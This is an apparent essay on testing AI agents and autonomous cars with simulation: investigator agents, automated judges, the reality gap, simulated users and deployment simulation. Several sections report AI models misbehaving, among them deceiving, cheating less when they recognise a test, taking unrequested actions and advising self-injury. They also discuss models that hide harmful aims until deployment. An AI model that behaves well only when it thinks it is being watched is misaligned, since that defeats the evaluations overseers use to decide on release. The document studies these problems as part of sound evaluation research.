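Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, trains models specifically to search for failures. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) introduced models that learn to write varied prompts that produce a given behaviour. Schwettmann's talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (2025) describes a method that starts with a rubric, a detailed description that a judge uses to decide whether the behaviour is present. The investigator agent earns a reward when the target model's reply matches the rubric.

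Rare behaviours pose the same problem here as the invoice agent did for falsification. If the target behaves badly in one reply out of a million, the investigator will get a long run of zero scores and have nothing to learn from. Transluce therefore has another model propose replies that might match the rubric, and uses them to calculate a lower bound on how likely a prompt is to produce the behaviour. For example, if one prompt gives a particular bad reply a probability of 1 in 10 million and another gives it 1 in 10,000, the second prompt is better, although neither would be likely to produce that reply in a hundred runs. Other bad replies are possible too, so the probability of this one is a lower bound for the whole behaviour.

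With this bound, the investigator found a prompt in which a simulated user with depression asked a Qwen model for help, and the model advised self-injury. Transluce has also tested Llama models, according to its entry in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*. Schwettmann acknowledges that the method finds situations that produce a behaviour but does not measure how likely they are in real use. Transluce wants to estimate that likelihood with data from real users or realistic simulations of them.

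### What somebody still has to think of

The methods divide the work between people and machines in different places.

| Method | What people provide | What the search or simulator adds |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stress testing | A definition of failure and probabilities for the disturbances | A likely sequence of disturbances that leads to failure |
| Waymo World Model | A prompt, a road layout, driving inputs or footage | The scene as the car's sensors would record it |
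| Petri | A seed and a list of scoring dimensions | The user, the tools and the course of the conversation |
| Bloom | A description of a behaviour | Scenarios that might bring it out |
| Investigator agents | A rubric for a behaviour | Prompts that make it more likely |

Bloom and the investigator agents can find an unexpected trigger for a behaviour that somebody has named. Testers who already worry that the invoice agent might pay the wrong creditor could describe that mistake to Bloom, which might well come up with a sold claim as the trigger. They would not give Bloom that description if the mistake had never occurred to them.

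Petri can catch unexpected failures better, because its judge scores every transcript on many dimensions, whatever the seed was about, including one for anything "concerning". In Grok 4, people reading the transcripts found unrequested action and deception occurring together, a combination that wasn't listed even though each behaviour already had a name. Finding unlisted kinds of failure still depends mostly on people. Anthropic says that it spends most of its seed-writing time on brainstorming, and that the best sources of unexpected ideas include real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues.

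### What a judge can miss

Many driving searches recognise failures with a collision detector, a simple rule that compares the positions of cars and pedestrians and reports a failure when they get too close. This rule misses a car that illegally passes a school bus with flashing lights, because the car hits nobody and may leave plenty of room. A search that also controlled a child running out from behind the bus could turn the violation into a collision, but only if somebody had put a child in the scenario.

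Waymo uses a broader judge, an AI model called the Waymo Critic, to examine driving in simulation and on the road. The Critic checks for unsafe behaviour, violations of traffic law, and discomfort such as rough braking. A judge given the rule about school buses can flag a car for breaking it even if no child appears. But each fault has to be identified before it can be added to the list, and most rules have exceptions. For example, a car may have to cross a solid line to get around a fallen tree, and a judge that treats every crossing as a fault will raise a false alarm.

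An agent's equivalent of a collision is an error message, a blocked command or a call to a forbidden tool. None of these occurs when the invoice agent pays a supplier that has sold its claim to a finance company. To recognise the mistake, the judge must have read the finance company's letter, which may have arrived 38 emails earlier, and understood that the money is now owed to that company. Gupta and colleagues warn that Bloom is less suitable for checking whether an agent has genuinely completed a task, because the judge may not be capable enough. Many of the invoice agent's failures call for this kind of check.

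Judging is easier when the judge is told what to look for. In Bloom's sabotage tests, the judge was given the target's secret task, which an ordinary monitor would not have. A judge asked "Did the agent pay whoever now owns the debt?" will probably answer correctly. If it is asked only whether anything went wrong, it may fail to connect the letter with the payment, just as the agent did.

Anthropic's *AuditBench* provides some evidence of this difficulty. It consists of 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, and an agent has to work out which behaviour a model has. The most effective tools had another model write diverse prompts for the model under investigation. But some tools that produced accurate evidence when tested on their own often did not improve the agent's results. Sometimes the agent used them too little, failed to separate the useful evidence from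 the rest, or drew the wrong conclusion.

### Ten bad runs in 100,000

Even a fairly accurate judge becomes hard to use when failures are rare. Suppose an agent completes 100,000 runs, of which 10 are dangerous. The judge catches 95% of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

| | Dangerous runs | Harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10 | 99,990 |
| Flagged by the judge | 9 or 10 | About 1,000 |

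Fewer than 1 in 100 of the flagged runs is dangerous. A person who spends five minutes on each would need 84 hours to find the nine or ten real failures, and might stop reading carefully long before then. For half of the flagged runs to be dangerous, the judge could wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,500 harmless runs.

A second judge helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent, it would keep 9 of the dangerous runs and reduce the false alarms to about 10. But two language models may flag the same harmless runs. If the second judge repeated half of the first one's false alarms, 500 would remain.

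Published checks of judges seldom show whether the judges are accurate enough for failures this rare. Gupta and colleagues compared Bloom's judge with people on 40 transcripts and found a rank correlation of 0.86, meaning they ranked the transcripts similarly. The transcripts were chosen from across the range of scores, which is sensible for testing agreement but very different from a collection in which nearly every transcript is harmless. Forty transcripts would also be too few to establish a low rate of false alarms, because a judge that wrongly flags 5% of harmless transcripts has a 13% chance of making no mistakes on 40 of them.

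A successful search makes failures easier to recognise, partly because it makes them more common. If 100 of 1,000 runs are dangerous, the same judge flags 95 of those 100 and 9 harmless runs, so 91% of its alarms are real. A judge that performs well on Petri's transcripts can therefore be almost useless on a large sample of ordinary tasks, even with the same error rates.

### Looking for patterns and differences

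To depend less on a list of faults, a person or model can read a transcript without a rubric and describe anything that seems odd. Many odd things are harmless, so this kind of open-ended audit produces an even higher share of false alarms than a narrow question does. It works best for generating suspicions that somebody then checks.

*Insights Generator* (2026) automates both parts for collections of agent transcripts. Some of its agents propose patterns and others test them. The testing agents start with statistics for the whole collection, then compare 50 to 100 transcripts in more detail and repeat the comparison with different samples. They must report whether the evidence confirms the pattern, refutes it or is inconclusive, and support their answer with quotations from individual runs. For the invoice agent, such a system could check a suspicion such as "payments go wrong after a change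 of creditor" against a year of records.

Testers can also group similar transcripts and read a few from each group. If the 1,000 false alarms fall into thirty groups, a person may be able to dismiss most of them after reading only a hundred transcripts. Grouping can reveal behaviour that nobody was looking for. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers examined agents in training that earned 0.02 points for each message they sent during certain phases. They sorted the transcripts using features, which are recurring patterns that software extracts from a language model's internal activity. One feature corresponded to duplicate messages, which was unsurprising given the reward. While investigating it by hand, the researchers noticed that the agents had also begun to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A search for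 repeated text confirmed that both kinds of duplication had become more frequent late in training.

That discovery was possible because the duplicate entries became common. Ten bad payments among 100,000 may not form a group of their own, and software that groups transcripts by topic would put them with the correct payments to the same suppliers. The testing agents in *Insights Generator* are not allowed to generalise from fewer than 20 transcripts in a comparison. This rule sensibly protects against coincidences, but it makes ten cases a weak basis for any finding.

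Comparing two versions of a system can reveal a failure that testers haven't described in advance. For example, they could have placed Waymo's software from before and after the August 2025 release behind the same simulated school bus. If the older version waited and the newer one drove on, even a tester who didn't know the traffic law would have had reason to investigate.

Lee and colleagues built a search on this idea. They run the new and old systems in two parallel simulators and give both the same sequence of random numbers. The search gets a bonus when the new system fails and an equal penalty when the old one does, so it looks for situations that only the new system handles badly. This version still requires a definition of failure. Testers could instead reward any large difference in behaviour, but they would then have to sort the improvements from the mistakes.

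Since an agent's behaviour varies from run to run, testers have to compare how often each version makes a mistake. If the old invoice agent pays a certain bill twice in 0 of 20 runs and the new one does so in 6 of 20, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Comparing versions cannot reveal a mistake that both make, such as paying suppliers that have sold their claims.

### Does a search find only what it rewards?

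One objection to all these searches is that they return only what their designers asked for. The best evidence for this comes from Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*. They simulated two cars approaching a crossing with two pedestrians, and counted a failure whenever the front car came within half a metre of a pedestrian or the other car. They ran adaptive stress testing first with its usual reward, then with an added bonus for failures that differed from those already found. To measure the difference, they divided each path into the same number of pieces and averaged the distances between the centres of corresponding pieces.

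| Type of failure | Usual reward | With a bonus for difference |
|---|---|---|
| The front car brakes too little and gets too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| A pedestrian walks up to the stopped car | 25 | 15 |
| The second car gets too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

With the usual reward, all 25 results were of a pedestrian walking into a stopped car, which is useless as a test because the car can't avoid it. With the bonus, the search found two other types of failure, both suggesting possible weaknesses in the cars' software.

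In another experiment, Corso and colleagues rewarded the search for finding collisions in which the car had broken a set of rules about safe distances and proper reactions. The usual reward had mostly produced collisions that were not the car's fault. With the new reward, the car behaved improperly in every collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run.

So the objection is partly right. A better reward made the search much more useful, but the definition of failure had included all three types in the table from the start. The bonus for varied paths helped the search explore that definition more fully, but could not extend it to other failures, such as a car passing a school bus.

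The objection is weaker for the transcripts a search produces. There are thousands of them, and they contain far more than the behaviour the search was rewarded for. An auditor trying to make the invoice agent pay twice might invent a letter saying that the supplier has sold its claim, just to make the mailbox confusing. If the agent then pays the supplier once, a judge looking for double payments gives the run a good score, even though the money went to the wrong party. A reader, or a judge checking for something else, could still find that mistake in the transcript.

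Testers should therefore keep their transcripts, including those of runs that passed. When the finance company's complaint arrives two months later, they can use a judge to search every old run for a change of creditor. They may find that the agent had made the same mistake in simulation long before deployment.

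## The gap between simulation and the real world

When the invoice agent pays the wrong creditor in a simulated mailbox, testers still don't know whether it would do the same with real emails and a real payment tool. They also don't know whether the runs that went well in simulation would have gone well in real use. Engineers who work on automated driving call the difference between simulated and real results the reality gap, and they have measured it by repeating simulated tests with real cars.

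### Fidelity for a purpose

Fidelity is how closely a simulation reproduces what would happen in the real world, for a stated purpose. No simulator copies everything, so the same one can have high fidelity for one purpose and low for another. According to practitioners in the study *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), which covers several companies that test automated driving, a simulator may be adequate for testing how a car plans its movements but unsuitable for testing its sensors.

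A simulated payment tool that answers every request with "paid" is enough to test whether the invoice agent asks for approval of invoices of €5,000 or more. Testing whether the agent pays bills twice also requires simulating the delay before a payment appears in the company's records. The real list of past payments doesn't show a new payment until the next morning. If the simulated list shows it immediately, the agent will notice duplicates in the test that it would overlook in real use. Adding logos and signatures to the emails would make the simulation look more real, but it would not fix this problem.

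Researchers studying the gap have compared what a car perceives more often than whether it drives safely. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies that measure the gap or try to reduce it. In 107 of them, researchers compared sensor data or what the car's software recognised in it. Only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and 8 reported pass/fail results or how often the automated system disengaged. A simulated camera image can differ from a real one in ways that never affect the driving, but a difference too small for a person to notice can change what the software does.

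There is even less evidence about this gap for AI agents. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) surveys the simulated environments that developers use to train and test agents. It found established ways to check that an environment works correctly, but little research on how to evaluate how closely it matches the real world.

### False alarms and misses

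A false alarm is a failure that happens only in simulation. Suppose a language model simulating the payment tool records a payment but later reports that the bill is still open. The agent then pays again, which it would not have done with a real database. A miss is a failure that happens only in the real world. For example, if the simulated payment list updates faster than the real one, the agent may pay twice in the real world but not in simulation.

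False alarms waste time and can lead developers to make a harmful repair, such as requiring a manager's approval for every payment. But a false alarm leaves a failed run that somebody can examine. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes one way to screen out false alarms. Testers repeat a failed driving test in two other simulators with equivalent capabilities and treat the failure as real only if it occurs in all three. This removes failures caused by one simulator's quirks, but it also removes real failures if only one simulator reproduces their cause.

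Real failures that a simulator misses matter more than false alarms, because nothing prompts testers to look for them. The simulated run ends well, the testers count the situation as safe, and the failure first happens when real money is involved. Repeating the test in other simulators helps only if one of them includes whatever the first left out. Because most simulated runs end well, even a low rate of misses among them can add up to more failures than the tests have found.

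### Twenty-three runs on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, checked a simulator's predictions with a real car, a Lincoln running Baidu's open-source driving system, Apollo 3.5. They built a digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, from laser scans and photographs. In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian walks into the road, hesitates and walks on. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, so a pedestrian 2.5 metres in front of that centre is almost touching the car.

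They simulated 1,294 versions of the scenario, varying when the pedestrian set off, how far he walked before hesitating and how long he hesitated. About 2% were unsafe. They then chose seven versions for the track, where a motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road, and ran each two to five times.

| Result in simulation | Versions | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
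| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe versions | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, with only safe versions nearby | 2 | 5 | 0 |

In one of the five confirmed failures, the car hit the dummy after failing to detect it for at least a second. Fourteen of the 15 runs that should have been safe were safe. In the other, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, although it had kept 5.85 metres away in simulation. When Fremont and colleagues ran the same version twice more, the car kept 5.73 and 6.36 metres away. Testers who tried this version only once on the track would probably have called it safe.

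These samples are very small. The simulator's predictions of danger were right in 5 out of 8 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 91% for their accuracy. Its predictions of safety were right in 14 out of 15, which gives an interval of 68% to 99.8%. Even these intervals are too narrow, because the calculation treats the runs as independent, but they are repeats of only seven versions.

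The one miss matters more than its share of the runs suggests, because simulation classified far more versions as safe (about 1,270) than as unsafe (about 26). If the rates from the track applied to all of them, about 16 of the unsafe versions and 85 of the safe ones would fail on the track. The true number of misses is probably much lower, because most of the track runs, including the miss, used versions that were already close to unsafe. But even if only 1 in 75 of the safe versions failed, the simulator would have missed about as many failures as it correctly predicted.

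Part of the gap came from the track equipment. The motor could not start automatically after a set delay, so someone had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. To correct for this, Fremont and colleagues simulated four track runs five times each, using the actual timing from each run. They measured the largest deviation between two paths, counting a metre of distance or a second of delay as one unit. The real and simulated paths still differed by 5 to 11 units on average.

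The five simulations of the same run also differed from one another by 1 to 4 units, because the driving software did not behave identically each time. One simulation therefore does not reliably predict the result of the next, even for the same run.

Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulator was useful for choosing track tests but not accurate enough to guarantee anything about the real car. Checking all 1,294 versions on the track would have been impractical, because eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day for about 25 runs.

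### Similar failure rates, different failures

A newer experiment shows more clearly where such differences come from. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) used a small model car on indoor tracks with obstacles to test two driving systems. One was a neural network that steered directly from camera images, and the other located obstacles with a depth sensor before planning a path.

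Both systems drove the same courses in the real world, in full simulation and in mixed reality, where software adds virtual objects to a real car's sensor data as it drives. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the road.

| System and course | Real car | Full simulation | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both systems, easy course | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Camera, hard course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
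| Depth sensor, hard course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The real car failed in 7 of 29 runs and the simulated car in 5. The simulator missed all seven real failures, and all five of its own were false alarms, so comparing only the totals would overstate its accuracy.

The researchers then gave the second system's planning software the exact positions of the obstacles, so it no longer depended on the depth sensor. The system passed all eight runs on the hard course, both in reality and in simulation. The real failures had come from imperfect sensing, which the simulator had left out. Mixed-reality tests reproduced these failures because they used the real sensors.

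The percentages come from a few runs with a toy car, so they are weak evidence about cars on roads. The method is still useful for agent testers, who can also replace one simulated part at a time with the real one. For example, they could give the invoice agent a copy of the company's real mailbox and database and simulate only the payments. If a failure appears that the full simulation missed, the imitation emails or records probably weren't realistic enough to reveal it. But mixed reality still needs a physical car, and copied mailboxes contain private data, so both methods lose some of the advantages of simulation.

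### Four parts of the gap for agents

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that agent developers are rediscovering a problem that robotics researchers have studied for years. It describes an agent's work as a loop in which the agent observes something, acts and changes its environment, and a reward measures how well it did. The gap is the agent's score in simulation minus its score on the same measure in the real world, and it can arise in any part of this loop.

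| Part of the loop | How simulation and reality can differ | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Real inputs contain typing errors, other languages and irrelevant text. | All the test invoices are clean English text, but a real supplier sends a blurred scan. |
| Action | Real systems offer many similar tools. | The test has one payment tool. The company also has an old one that skips the check for repeated invoice numbers. |
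| Transition | Real tools time out or return incomplete answers. | A payment goes through but the receipt never arrives, so the agent pays again. |
| Reward | The test score leaves out something that matters in use. | The test accepts any payment that matches an order, even if the supplier has sold its claim. |

Liu and colleagues support the first part with figures from an earlier study of requests in several languages. When the instructions changed from English to Chinese, the error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5% for GPT-5 and from 5.5% to 46.5% for Qwen3-Next-80B. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in the tool's fields in Chinese when English was required. An English-only test suite would have missed these failures.

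The reward part of the gap differs from the rest because the agent may behave the same way in the test and at work while only the judge's verdict is wrong, so making the simulated mailbox more realistic would not help.

Liu and colleagues recommend domain randomisation, a remedy from robotics that varies the simulated conditions so widely that real conditions are likely to fall within the range. For agents, testers could add typing errors, decoy tools with the same name as the right one, or payment tools that sometimes time out. Like adaptive stress testing, this covers only the disturbances that somebody has listed.

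The formula for the gap also has a weakness, which the toy car illustrates. Because the formula takes the difference between two average scores, the result can be close to zero when false alarms and misses cancel out. To check whether a simulator finds the right failures, testers have to compare results scenario by scenario.

### Tools played by a language model

In 2023, Ruan and colleagues introduced ToolEmu, an early simulator in which a language model plays the tools. GPT-4 received a tool's description and the agent's request, then wrote a reply the tool might give. This let the researchers test agents with 36 sets of tools, including ones for banking and email, without building any of them. A second model judged whether the agent had done something risky.

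Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified could also happen with real tools. The rest were false alarms caused by the simulated tools or the judge. The reviewers only examined failures that had already appeared in simulation, so they could not find the ones ToolEmu missed. Finding those requires running the agent with real tools, which ToolEmu was meant to avoid.

### Simulated customers are too helpful

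Researchers have compared simulated users with real people more thoroughly than they have compared any other part of an agent's simulated world with its real counterpart. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. The agent must handle requests such as changing a flight or returning goods, following the company's rules and updating its database. A language model normally plays the customer. Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people to play the same customers in 165 tasks, collected three conversations for each task, and compared the results with those from 31 language-model simulators. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout.

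With people, the agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable.

The simulators' behaviour suggests why. Short messages made up 29.0% of what people wrote but 1.0% of what GPT-4o wrote when it played the customer. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. Simulated customers tended to give their name, email address and order number at the start, whereas people often asked for help and left the agent to find out those details. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, and simulators were more likely to suggest another approach.

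Zhou and colleagues summarised such differences in an index from 0 to 100. It averages four scores for behaviour, one for how closely the agent's success rate with the simulator matches its success rate with people, and one for how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while different groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

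More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically. In a small trial on 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people they had studied. Some features of its behaviour became more human, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The difference in success rates may come partly from how the test is scored, as well as from the customers' manners. The test checks whether the final database exactly matches one expected result, so a person who departs slightly from the script can cause a failure. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed it to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. This mismatch between the check and human judgment is a reward gap, separate from the gap between real and simulated customers.

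Simulated users can make an agent look either better or worse than real users do. The agent succeeded less often with four models specially trained to imitate people than with people, apparently because the models were poor at following the role-play instructions. A lower success rate therefore does not necessarily mean that a test is more realistic.

The study measured success at routine tasks, not safety, but helpful simulated users could also hide dangerous behaviour. In a test, a simulated clerk might tell the invoice agent, "Our supplier has sold this claim, so please check who should receive the money." A real clerk might write only "can you sort out the overdue one" and then be unavailable. The agent could pass the test and still pay the wrong company when it gets the real clerk's message.

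Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad tests and then having people complete a smaller set of easy and difficult tasks. If the main conclusions change when people replace the simulator, testers should not trust the simulator for that purpose. However, the study's participants were role-playing and mostly came from one English-speaking American population, so a company would learn more from testing with its own clerks.

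### When the system recognises the test

Ordinary driving software is not designed to behave differently when it is being tested, but Volkswagen deliberately installed software that did. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of putting a "defeat device" in its diesel cars. The software detected official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully switched on the pollution controls only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A more accurate test bench would have helped only if it also removed the signs that the software used.

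Language models can recognise tests without being programmed to, because they learn about tests from their training data and many test scenarios look artificial. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, whether or not it changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which the model recognised a web-search test and decrypted the test's answers.

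Researchers usually measure how well a model recognizes tests by showing it transcripts and asking which ones come from tests. They report the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. In 2025, Needham and colleagues tried this with nine models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best results were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents.

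Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues ran a newer version with 12 models and 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models tested each scored higher than the same company's older models. These scores are not directly comparable with the 2025 scores because the transcripts were different.

Every model also tended to rate conversations written by Claude models as more like real use, whoever the user was. This reveals a flaw in how such tests are built. If a researcher takes most real conversations from one model and most tests from another, a high score for telling them apart may partly reflect writing style.

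Asking a model whether it is being tested also makes a test easier to recognise. A model that can spot a test when asked may never consider the possibility during a task such as paying invoices, so Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound on spontaneous recognition, provided the model answers honestly. Counting how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning gives only a lower bound, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), because a model may recognise a test without writing it down and testers often see only part of its reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that six open models all distinguished tests from real use in their internal activity.

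### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

Recognizing a test distorts its result only if the model then acts differently, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness was measured. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that adding or removing statements such as "this is a test" in the reasoning of open models had at most small effects on their answers. The same paper reports that similar changes did affect how often models acted covertly in another experiment.

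One of the strongest effects so far comes from a brief test of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest public model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task that offered an easy way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice did this work in a couple of days, reported the comparison for a single task and called the results very tentative. If the results hold up, recognisable tests could lead testers to seriously underestimate how often Fable 5.2 cheats in ordinary work.

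OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. Their paper, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, examines how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models made the right decision less often in safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. These tests would therefore have made the agents look more dangerous than they were.

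Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Saying only that the task was an evaluation made no significant difference. Naming its purpose correctly raised the success rate substantially, and naming a wrong purpose lowered it. The invoice agent, for example, could be told correctly that "this test checks whether you notice a change of creditor" or wrongly that "this test checks how fast you clear the mailbox". An agent that wrongly guesses the second purpose may hurry past a warning it would have taken seriously at work.

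This may partly explain the result for Fable 5.2, since the added sentence told the model both that it was being tested and that the test measured its behaviour. The explanation remains uncertain because the two studies also used different models and tasks. Awareness may still be harmful even though "this is an evaluation" had no effect, since the sentence adds no information if the model has already recognised the test.

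Some of the most capable models now show signs of acting on this recognition. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 describes audits in which another model, with access to Mythos's internal activity, looked for signs that Mythos treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. It found them in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how large the effect was or whether it made the behaviour better or worse. Without that information, readers cannot tell how to correct the results.

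Testers can also end up with no result when a model recognises that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

### Making tests harder to recognise

One response is to make tests more realistic. For example, Williams and colleagues report that models suspected they were being tested about as rarely in OpenAI's simulated deployments, which start from real conversations, as in real use.

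But in the more realistic coding audits by Kissane and colleagues, models cheated about as often as before. Either awareness had little effect on cheating there, or the models could still recognise the audits as tests. Some dangerous scenarios are also hard to disguise because the situation itself is unusual. An agent that finds an unguarded password, a large sum of money and a reason to take it, all within ten emails, has grounds for suspicion however realistic the emails are.

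Brazilek and Ornament (2026), in *Plan B for Alignment*, raise the more basic objection that a model with hidden harmful aims might behave well by default and misbehave only when it is certain that it is in real use. Removing the signs of a test would not expose such a model, because it would still lack proof that it is in real use. Nobody has shown that a current model follows this strategy. Brazilek and Ornament propose making real use look more like a test, so that the model can never be certain.

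But a model that doubts whether its surroundings are real might also take less care. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues note that a model can behave badly in a simulation because it recognises that its actions have no consequences. An invoice agent that mistook the live payment tool for a simulated one might make a real payment as a test.

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can try to suppress its awareness of being tested directly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* reports that when Anthropic used a similar method on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model became more likely to take harmful actions in some test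 scenarios. Its ordinary test results may have been too favourable. Most outside testers cannot use this method because they lack access to the model's internals. The adjustment may also change more than awareness, so some of the new misbehaviour could be a side effect.

Developers could also try to prevent recognition during training. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) suggests removing information about specific tests and monitoring methods from training data. Cam acknowledges that the case for this relies heavily on intuition and still needs experiments. Removing the information might stop a model from recognising a published test by name, but it would not make an implausible mailbox look real.

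The invoice testers can at least measure how much their results depend on what the agent is told about the test. They could run each scenario with no mention of a test, with a statement that it is a test, with a correct account of the test's purpose, and with an incorrect one. If the share of bad payments changes much between versions, they should not use the figure from any one version to predict what will happen in real use. If it hardly changes, the agent may behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, or it may have recognised the test in every version. The testers can distinguish these explanations only by comparing the results with the agent's behaviour in real use.

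## Testing on situations sampled from real use

Testers can make their scenarios more realistic by sampling them from real use instead of inventing them. A random sample of a company's old emails follows its operational profile, so nobody has to estimate how often each situation occurs. If one invoice in 200 is a reminder, about one sampled invoice in 200 will be too. The sample may also contain situations that no tester would have thought of, such as a letter from a finance company.

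### Replaying recorded drives

Self-driving car engineers call this log replay. They record a car's sensor data on ordinary trips, feed the recordings to a new version of the software and look at what it would have done.

The other road users in a recording cannot react to the new software, which can cause false alarms, such as a simulated rear-end collision when the new software brakes earlier than the old software did.

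The opposite mistake is harder to notice. Suppose the recorded car signalled before it changed lanes, and a lorry slowed down to let it in. The new software changes lanes without signalling, but the recorded lorry still slows down, so the test misses a manoeuvre that could cause a crash.

Engineers can let a driver model take over the other vehicles, as Schuldes and colleagues do, but then the reactions are simulated. They can also stop the replay before anyone would have had time to react. Stopping early keeps the situation authentic but shows only the beginning of what the new software would do.

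### Replaying conversations

Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, took the second approach with ChatGPT. They replay a real conversation up to one of the user's messages and let a new model write only the next reply, so no user has to react to it. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
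2. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and fix the judge's instructions for each one. The share of replies that the judge marks as bad is the forecast, which can inform the decision to release the model.
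5. After the release, they use the same judge on real conversations with the new model. They check whether they missed an important kind of misbehaviour, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction and how close the forecast was.

The last step makes the forecast easy to refute, which is rare among safety tests.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations held with four GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. Software first removed identifying information, then a GPT-5 model checked the final replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as helping with violent crime or encouraging delusions. The other nine include inventing a tool's output and claiming that unfinished work is done.

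The sample left out business accounts, programs that call the model directly, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and every conversation with an attached file. The main results are therefore about chatbots, and something like the invoice agent would probably fall into at least one of the excluded groups.

### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with two simpler ones. The first came from OpenAI's existing "challenging prompts" tests, which use real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The second assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as with the previous model.

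Simulation was much better than the challenging prompts at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Of the 13 comparable rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation got the direction right for 12 (92%) and the challenging prompts for 7 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where they had produced no failures from either model and so predicted no change. The gap narrows when smaller changes are included, with simulation right for 20 of 27 rates and the challenging prompts for 16. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including those that the challenging prompts do not cover, simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the larger changes.

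OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts of how often a behaviour would occur were off by a median factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that occurs in 10 of 100,000 replies, an error of this size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. The correlation between forecast and actual rates, over 60 pairs, was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

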